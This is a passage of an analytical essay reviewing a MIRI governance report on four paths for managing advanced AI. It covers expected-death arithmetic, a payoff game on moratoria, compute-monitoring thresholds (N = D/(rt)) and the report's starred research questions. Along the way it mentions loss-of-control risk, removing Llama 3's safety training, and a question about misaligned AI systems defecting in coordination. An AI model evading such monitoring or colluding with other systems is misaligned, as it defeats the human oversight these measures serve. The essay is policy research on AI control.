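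The difference can change a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy carries a 10 percent chance of a war that kills 50 million people, and another carries a 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion, leaving nobody to recover. The expected deaths are 5 million under the first policy and 80 million under the second. By this measure, the second policy is 16 times worse, although its disaster is ten times less likely.

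One author agreed that the report conflates the two scales, and answered that readers can weight the four risks as they like. The author accepted that policymakers might one day face hard trade-offs between the risks, but thought the right decision-makers were nowhere near making them, and so felt comfortable lumping the risks together for now. "But perhaps this is the wrong call", the author added. It may well be, because the report is intended for people in the US national security community, whose job includes weighing the risk of war against other dangers.

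One commenter doubted that a long pause could survive one country acting alone. An author replied with the example of a world that had got rid of its advanced AI chips, where a forbidden project would take a long time and be very easy to detect. That is a good answer for a world without the chips, but the draft agreement the team later published keeps the chips and puts them under monitoring, so it depends much more on inspectors catching a violation quickly.

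A third reader objected to one of the report's research questions, about how to concentrate more AI development in the United States. The reader suggested that most governments currently fear a rival great power with advanced AI more than they fear a misaligned system. As long as they do, concentrating development in one country could cause the war that the agenda is meant to prevent. The reader had no solution but thought a clearer understanding of what each government stands to gain and lose would help in designing a Halt. The objection is serious, and the authors didn't reply to it in the thread.

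The last commenter focused less on the four paths and argued that policymakers should use AI systems heavily before restricting them, and that chipmakers could pause without waiting for regulation. But a chipmaker that paused alone would lose its customers to competitors. The commenter also wanted chipmakers to get advanced hardware to skilled users, which is hard to combine with a pause.

Barnett and Scher posted the same summary on the Effective Altruism Forum on May 5, 2025. It reached a score of 67, but its only comment is an automatic summary by the forum's software. The votes suggest that some readers valued the post, but they don't show which claims those readers accepted.

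### Outside writing about MIRI's position

The essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* engages with the report's argument and interprets the ranking as partly a claim about how many ways a Halt could come about. Other work discusses MIRI more generally.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three "imaginaries", or pictures of the future that shape how people want to govern AI. In MIRI's, AI is mainly a threat to human survival, so the world needs strict limits and global coordination. In the second, taken from a manifesto, more technology can solve every material problem. The third comes from people who think society can reshape AI or reject it. The paper describes MIRI's picture of AI fairly, but that description doesn't establish whether a Halt is safer than mutual sabotage.

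*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Abecassis's essay on deterrence as one of several differing views of MAIM, without taking a side. It also describes the effect of AGI and superintelligence on international relations as very hard to predict, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond. That is a reason to be wary of any ranking. Barnett and Scher's ratings have only three levels, so they can tolerate a lot of error, but each one still requires a guess about both the technology and the response to it.

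### What a halt is worth to a government

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is close to what the LessWrong reader wanted, an analysis of what governments stand to gain and lose. It uses a formal model of competition between great powers to test the common claim that self-interest makes a moratorium impossible. The model compares racing with a moratorium under different assumptions about each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain everyone is. In the model, a mutual moratorium can serve both sides when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy.

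A much simpler game, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Two equal powers each get 0 if both halt. If one of them wins a race, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. A catastrophe costs each of them 100. Suppose first that both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent. A government that breaks the halt while its rival keeps it can expect

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

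That is better than 0, so the halt fails. If both governments put the chance at 20 percent, breaking the halt is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

and both prefer to keep it. The break-even chance is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 percent.

Even at a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a government that thinks its rival is already racing may want to race too. If it holds back, it can expect a payoff of 0.8 × (−10) − 0.2 × 100 = −28, because it will either lose the race or die in the catastrophe. If it joins, has an even chance of winning and doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, it can expect −20. The halt therefore holds only while each government is confident that the other has stopped. In this game, the monitoring in an Off Switch matters as much as agreement about the danger.

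The game also helps explain the LessWrong reader's worry. A government that fears its rival more than it fears misaligned AI is roughly in the 5 percent case. Concentrating AI development in the United States would not change that estimate and would make Beijing less confident that Washington had stopped.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", with signs that this is beginning to change. This supports Barnett and Scher's claim that a Halt is possible in principle and their emphasis in 2025 on persuading people first, but it doesn't suggest that a Halt is close.

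### Nine variables instead of four paths

Barnett and Scher name two works from 2024 as the most similar to theirs: *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* by Martin and colleagues, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* by Reuel and colleagues. Other schemes divide the future differently. Greenblatt's plans, for example, differ in how much political will they assume.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, produced one of the more systematic schemes. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios for the transition to advanced AI, including some in which capabilities plateau. They stopped updating the content in April 2025, a month before Barnett and Scher published, so the two comparisons developed separately.

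The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, chosen to be as independent of each other as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. Another is whether anyone knows a method that reliably gives AI systems their developers' goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. Two others are whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether anyone has openly released a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations.

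Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest by similarity. For instance, they ruled out a US-China arms race in worlds where AI can't yet automate AI research, reasoning that governments probably wouldn't treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This rule removes a quarter of the 512 worlds. Barnett and Scher probably wouldn't accept it, since they think a US National Project could begin as soon as officials understand what AI means for military power.

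Two of the nine questions capture much of the difference between MIRI's paths. The first is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched large projects to gain a decisive advantage. The second is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models. A Halt would need such an agreement. A US National Project would probably involve rival projects but no agreement, while Light-Touch starts with neither. None of the nine questions is specifically about mutual sabotage, so the scheme largely misses a possibility that MIRI's comparison includes.

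An advantage of the scheme is that it treats the difficulty of alignment as a variable, so a reader can ask what a treaty or an arms race would look like if alignment is solvable. Barnett and Scher assume a level of difficulty from the start and rate the four paths on that basis. Their approach produces a recommendation, unlike the scheme's 512 possible worlds, but a reader who thinks alignment is manageable has to redo the ratings.

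### Options missing from the four paths

The commenter who doubted that a pause would last also suggested adding a branch to MIRI's diagram in which national or coalition AIs merge. The value of a merger would depend heavily on timing. If countries pooled their efforts before anyone had built a dangerous system, they would have less reason to race and could go slowly. A merger after each had built a superintelligence might settle who holds power, but it would come too late to ensure that any of the systems obeyed.

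Barnett and Scher mention a joint scientific project, but only as something that might follow a Halt. The agreement that the Centre for Future Generations describes is broader. It could ban the most advanced models or restrict their development to designated international companies. In the second case, countries would develop the models jointly without halting first. MIRI would object that sharing a project doesn't make alignment easier, and that the countries involved could still rush for the economic benefits. But they would not fear that a rival was about to win, which is one of the main reasons for haste in the US National Project.

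Middle powers have few choices in the four paths. Washington, Beijing and the AI companies make most of the decisions, partly because Barnett and Scher write for an American audience. Other governments have begun to think about their own positions. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister, held a full-day scenario workshop in Ottawa on what next-generation AI means for national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the workshop.

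A middle power like Canada is unlikely to win a race to superintelligence or to deter one by threatening sabotage. But middle powers can decide whether to host data centres, and a few control parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can quickly replace. The Netherlands, home to ASML, could do more to slow AI development than most countries with larger armies. Together, these governments might be able to demand inspections before the United States and China agree on anything. They would also have good reason to distrust a Halt that those two countries ran alone at first.

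The comparison's most important omission for current politics is regulated development short of a halt, which is roughly what Amodei and several members of Congress are asking for. Barnett and Scher discuss many of the individual measures as ways to improve Light-Touch, but they don't rate a world in which a government licenses frontier development and can block a particular training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats domestic regulation of frontier AI as a separate setting, alongside international agreements, industry self-regulation, and rules set by marketplaces and platforms. Of the 20 mechanisms it rates for governing AI systems already in use, none is central in all four settings, and only one, keeping a model running within a legal jurisdiction, is central in three.

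That result gives some reason to doubt that ordinary regulation will also build an Off Switch. Some tools, such as a register of data centres, would serve both purposes. Others may work well for a national regulator but do little to reassure a foreign government.

Adding regulated development to the table wouldn't necessarily change which path ranks safest. The Halt already has the lowest possible risk rating on everything except lock-in, so a fifth path could be rated safer only on lock-in. Suppose strong regulation deserved a "mid" for loss of control and war, and a "low" for misuse and lock-in. If the four risks are weighted equally and low, mid and high count as 0, 1 and 2, its total risk score would be 2, compared with 1 for the Halt. It would still rank safer than the other three paths, and a government might think it far easier to achieve than a Halt.

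### Where other rankings agree

Several outside writers share MIRI's low opinion of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recommends deterrence and specific forms of cooperation instead. That position fits MIRI's table, which puts Threat of Sabotage ahead of the US National Project. But the paper is more hopeful about deterrence than Barnett and Scher are, even though it warns that missiles might become the only way to stop a project if data centres are better protected.

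Hastings-Woodhouse concludes from similar dangers that anyone running a centralised American project should have plans ready for a pause, a nuclear-armed rival's threat of attack, the theft of model weights and a power grab from within. These plans should be about as detailed as the nuclear war plan the United States kept from 1961 to 2003. Barnett and Scher instead treat the same dangers as reasons not to start the project. Planning for them makes sense if the government will start the project anyway, but having a plan for responding to a nuclear threat doesn't make the threat acceptable.

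Greenblatt comes closest to MIRI's ranking. His safest plan is also his most demanding, but he would put more of the effort into less ambitious plans.

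## The research questions the report sets

Much of Barnett and Scher's report, like Greenblatt's advice, is about where to put effort. For each path, they list questions that someone would have to answer to make the path work, make it less dangerous or leave it for something better, about 400 questions in all. They expected to make progress on only a few and encouraged other researchers to take up the rest.

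### How the agenda is built

Barnett and Scher sort the questions by path and add a general part, "Understanding the world", for those that matter whatever governments do. This part covers the world's stock of AI chips, the cost of running models, what leaders in Washington and Beijing want from AI, and whether models really are "spiky", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder.

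Most questions have narrower sub-questions, and many include references to earlier work. Cross-references link questions under different paths. For example, a researcher studying how well rivals could observe each other's projects under Threat of Sabotage has to consult the questions about monitoring compute for a Halt, because inspectors and saboteurs need to find the same data centres.

The questions vary widely in scope. One is where the most advanced chip factories are, which might take an afternoon to answer. Another is "what is morally good for the universe". The report acknowledges that many of its questions are still one or two steps away from a well-defined project.

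The report uses four tags to show who could work on a question and when. NC means "not concrete", as in the question of what would help protect algorithmic secrets. GOV marks work best suited to people in the US government, such as finding the back channels that could calm a crisis. DEV marks work for AI developers, who know best how well they guard their model weights. F marks questions for the future, such as how likely a war would be once a national project was under way. Some items have several tags. The advice that developers should implement good security for their algorithmic secrets is tagged NC, GOV and DEV. An outside researcher could start now on most of the questions without a tag.

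A star marks the questions the authors consider especially important. The starred questions and their sub-questions make up about 40 percent of the projects, or roughly 160.

### The starred questions

Barnett and Scher collect the starred questions in a table of 18 entries and rate how much an answer would help with each path. The version below keeps their ratings of "very" and "medium" helpful, and groups the questions by what an answer would settle.

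| What it would settle | Question | Off Switch and Halt | US National Project | Light-Touch | Threat of Sabotage | Understanding the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of compute | Trends in the compute that frontier AI needs | Very | Very | Medium | Medium | Very |
| Control of compute | Whether compute governance is viable | Very | Very | – | – | Very |
| Control of compute | How to monitor compute that governments know about | Very | Medium | – | Medium | – |
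| Control of compute | Security for algorithmic secrets | Very | Very | Medium | Very | – |
| Control of compute | Levers other than compute and security | Very | Very | – | – | Medium |
| Control of compute | Understanding and forecasting what models can do | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Very |
| Control of compute | Trends in the cost of inference | Medium | – | – | Medium | Very |
| Off Switch | Its detailed design and how to build it | Very | Medium | – | – | – |
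| Off Switch | How to build common understanding and win support | Very | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Emergencies | A suitable response plan | Very | Very | Very | Medium | – |
| Lead and racing | How to measure the US lead | Medium | Very | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Lead and racing | How a US project could bring in other projects | Medium | Very | – | – | – |
| Lead and racing | How a US project might gain a decisive strategic advantage | – | Very | – | Very | – |
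| Lead and racing | How to reduce racing between nations | Medium | Very | – | Medium | – |
| Lead and racing | How to reduce racing between US companies | Medium | – | Very | – | – |
| Noticing danger | Safety research to have ready for automated researchers | – | Very | Medium | – | – |
| Noticing danger | A safety plan that either works or reveals the danger | Medium | Very | Very | – | Medium |
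| Noticing danger | How a US project would realise its strategy is too dangerous | – | Very | – | – | Medium |

The seven entries on compute matter beyond this agenda because, as Barnett and Scher point out, a large share of AI governance research assumes that compute is a useful thing to control. If it isn't, many people are working on the wrong problem. The entries on algorithmic secrets and other levers are included partly in case that assumption is wrong. Barnett and Scher also describe a middle case, in which dangerous AI needs a great deal of compute at first but the amount needed falls quickly. Controls would then delay dangerous AI for some time but do little else.

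MIRI asks which objections officials will raise to an Off Switch, and accepts that some will be valid and require changes to the plan. To win support, it also suggests building harmless demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities and keeping a database of misbehaviour by AI systems already in use. It asks whether developers could reduce racing between nations by signalling friendliness, for instance by writing non-aggression into the published rules for a model's behaviour.

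Four entries would help with all four paths and the general part: tracking compute trends, forecasting capabilities, measuring the US lead, and building common understanding. A funder who doubts MIRI's ranking could support work on any of these entries without much fear of wasting money.

Barnett and Scher call the US National Project reckless, yet they rate 12 of the 18 entries very helpful for it, compared with eight for the Off Switch and Halt. This is partly because they think the US government may start such a project anyway, and several of these entries are about making it less dangerous or getting out of it. But people could also use the answers for other purposes. Barnett and Scher say that absorbing other developers could speed the project up, as well as give it more room to be careful.

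None of the 18 entries comes from the chapter on Threat of Sabotage, and only two are very helpful for that path. The gap is odd because the authors say that thinking about sabotage is still at an early stage, and they rank the path second in their risk ratings.

### From a question to a project

In the Off Switch chapter, the entry on compute trends becomes the more practical question of which compute governments must monitor once a Halt begins. Barnett and Scher want governments to monitor as little as they safely can. Researchers first have to choose the scale of harm to prevent, because a rule meant to prevent extinction might exempt some computing that a rule meant to prevent millions of deaths would have to cover.

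Researchers then need to decide which activities are dangerous. Initial training, post-training and inference take very different amounts of compute, and a simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a forbidden activity takes *D* operations, each chip performs *r* useful operations per second, and inspectors want any secret attempt to take at least *t* seconds, so that they have time to find it. The largest cluster they can leave unmonitored is then

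N = D / (rt).

MIRI's estimates imply that an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a dangerous training run takes at least 10²⁶ operations, governments can ignore clusters of up to about 3,000 chips, since these would need a year (about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) to complete one. If 10²⁴ operations are enough, the limit falls to about 30 chips, and if 10²³ are enough, it falls to three. Governments could monitor every cluster of 3,000 chips without most people noticing, but monitoring every group of four would mean going into ordinary offices and university departments.

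Barnett and Scher therefore ask whether post-training can make a model more capable or only change its behaviour, for example by making it willing to help with harmful requests. They cite a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing the safety training from Llama 3, an openly released model, in minutes. No limit on cluster size is likely to catch something that quick, so governments would have to stop the weights of dangerous models from spreading. But removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything new, so the threshold for monitoring depends more on whether post-training can add dangerous abilities with little compute.

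Giving a system more computing time for each answer raises a similar problem. Future systems might also keep learning while people use them, in which case monitors who had been watching only for training runs would have to pay more attention to ordinary use.

The formula also assumes that all the chips are in one place. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft agreement, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If ten sites of that size could train one model together at half their normal efficiency, they would need about five months. A limit on cluster size works only if distributed training remains inefficient, so Barnett and Scher ask how far the technique has advanced.

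The research questions also cover hardware not sold as AI chips, including gaming processors, ordinary data-centre processors and those in home computers. One narrower question is what fraction of the world's computing power each provides.

That question is small enough for one person to work on. A researcher could multiply sales figures by published chip speeds, subtract discarded machines, and allow for the slow connections between the rest. If a gaming processor did a tenth of an H100's useful work (an invented figure), 160 would match a cluster of 16 H100s. The result would help show whether governments could exempt home computers from the rules, which may decide whether the public accepts them.

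The agenda's next task is to combine all these answers into a forecast and use it to set a rule for which clusters to monitor. The rule might depend on a cluster's speed or electricity use.

### Answers since May 2025

The Technical Governance Team has answered some of its own questions. The agenda suggested drafting an initial agreement that countries could use to monitor compute, and Scher and colleagues had done so by November 2025. They also addressed the question of which compute to monitor, proposing any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

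The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters fits some of the draft's rules better than others. A cluster of that size would need only about ten weeks to reach 10²³ operations, the limit for further training of an existing model, so someone could break that rule fairly quickly with no inspector watching. The drafters could lower the chip limit, which would mean monitoring many more people, or rely on keeping the most capable models from people who would misuse them.

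Fellows have taken on smaller questions. In *Announcing* (2025), the post that introduced the team's research fellowship, William Brewer and Peter Barnett described an eight-week programme for early 2026 that paid $1,200 a week. Fellows would spend the first week choosing a well-defined project. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project that MIRI published in August 2026, addresses the inference question. That question matters for the draft agreement, which limits training but lets people keep running existing models.

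The team's most useful evidence on whether compute governance is viable is its July 2025 survey of technical measures. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans that would halt dangerous AI to some extent. These were their own two plans, MAIM, *A Narrow Path*, which proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, and *Keep the Future Human*, which would enforce limits through the chips themselves and make developers of the riskiest systems more liable for harm. All five plans need substantial control over compute, but the survey doesn't show that such control will work, and most of the plans also depend on some measure that doesn't yet have a working prototype.

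The survey's ratings also help answer the question about other levers. Tracking key researchers, protecting whistleblowers and forbidding AI systems to help with AI research face no technical hurdle. But defining which research to prohibit still needs significant work, and until that is done, officials who track a researcher won't know what to look for. Similarly, the survey rates monitoring inside data centres as ready, but not the criteria for choosing which ones to monitor. Controls on consumer hardware get the lowest rating.

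The question of the US lead also has some partial answers. The agenda divides it into chips, smuggling, models, money and staff. It also covers how much governments can find out about foreign projects, for example by watching the power grid near a data centre for signs of a training run. Existing estimates of Huawei's computing capacity and of how soon a Chinese company could catch up during an American pause answer different parts of the question, so an official who quotes only one will get a misleading picture.

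According to MIRI's summary of a 2024 paper by Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but they can't reliably forecast what later models will do. Better tests would therefore help with the report's entry on forecasting capabilities, but more testing of the same kind won't solve this basic problem.

Fourteen months before the Hugging Face breach, the agenda's questions about emergencies included how to prevent coordinated defection by misaligned AI systems. The agenda also asked about systems for reporting incidents, and the planned channel between the United States and China is a partial answer. But Barnett and Scher wanted a plan for what governments do after a report arrives. MIRI's *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, published in August 2026, offers a framework for predicting whether society will respond to such warnings. The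 Hugging Face breach would be a good test of the framework, since people drew such different conclusions from the breach.

Another question on the agenda is whether companies that agreed to slow down would face antitrust concerns. A court may answer this in the subscribers' lawsuit. A further question is how a national project would realise it was in danger. The safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help a warning reach the right people, but they don't specify which test result should lead a scientist to raise one.

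### The limits of the agenda

Eight of the 18 starred entries mention the United States or its government. Only one mentions China, in a question about whether the US government can stop China from getting enough chips to build dangerous models. Even the GOV tag refers only to the US government. This suits the report's intended readers, but a Halt needs Chinese consent as much as American consent. The agenda includes questions about how good China's chips, models and engineers are, but much less about what evidence would convince Chinese leaders that American laboratories had stopped, or what those leaders would want in return. Researchers who read Chinese and know the country's politics could add a good deal.

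Barnett and Scher also give only a short list of questions about the institutions for a pause because, they write, these "are not our area of expertise". They ask which legal tools could restrict AI research, which institutions a pause would need, whether existing institutions could do the work, and what countries could handle at home. Elsewhere they ask who should control an Off Switch and what the chain of command would be. None of these questions has a star.

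MIRI's team is honest about the gap in its expertise, but the omission is damaging, because officials are unlikely to support an Off Switch without knowing who could use it against them. The team still had to choose voting rules, vetoes and terms of withdrawal when it wrote its draft agreement. Lawyers and diplomats who have spent careers on such choices might have chosen differently.

Some answers will also be hard for outsiders to check. Barnett and Scher note that much of the history of international sabotage is probably classified, so independent researchers could study it but might not get far. Other answers may be unwise to publish. One of the agenda's questions is which algorithmic secrets developers should guard most tightly, and spies could use a public list to decide what to steal.

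The stars don't narrow the work down much. If each of the roughly 160 starred projects took one fellow eight weeks, together they would take about 25 years of work, and many would take longer than eight weeks. The authors think dangerous AI could arrive in the 2020s. They explain why each starred question matters but don't rank the 18 or say which answers the others depend on. A new researcher might reasonably start with how much compute dangerous AI requires, because the rules for monitoring, the length of breakout times and the value of export controls all depend on it.
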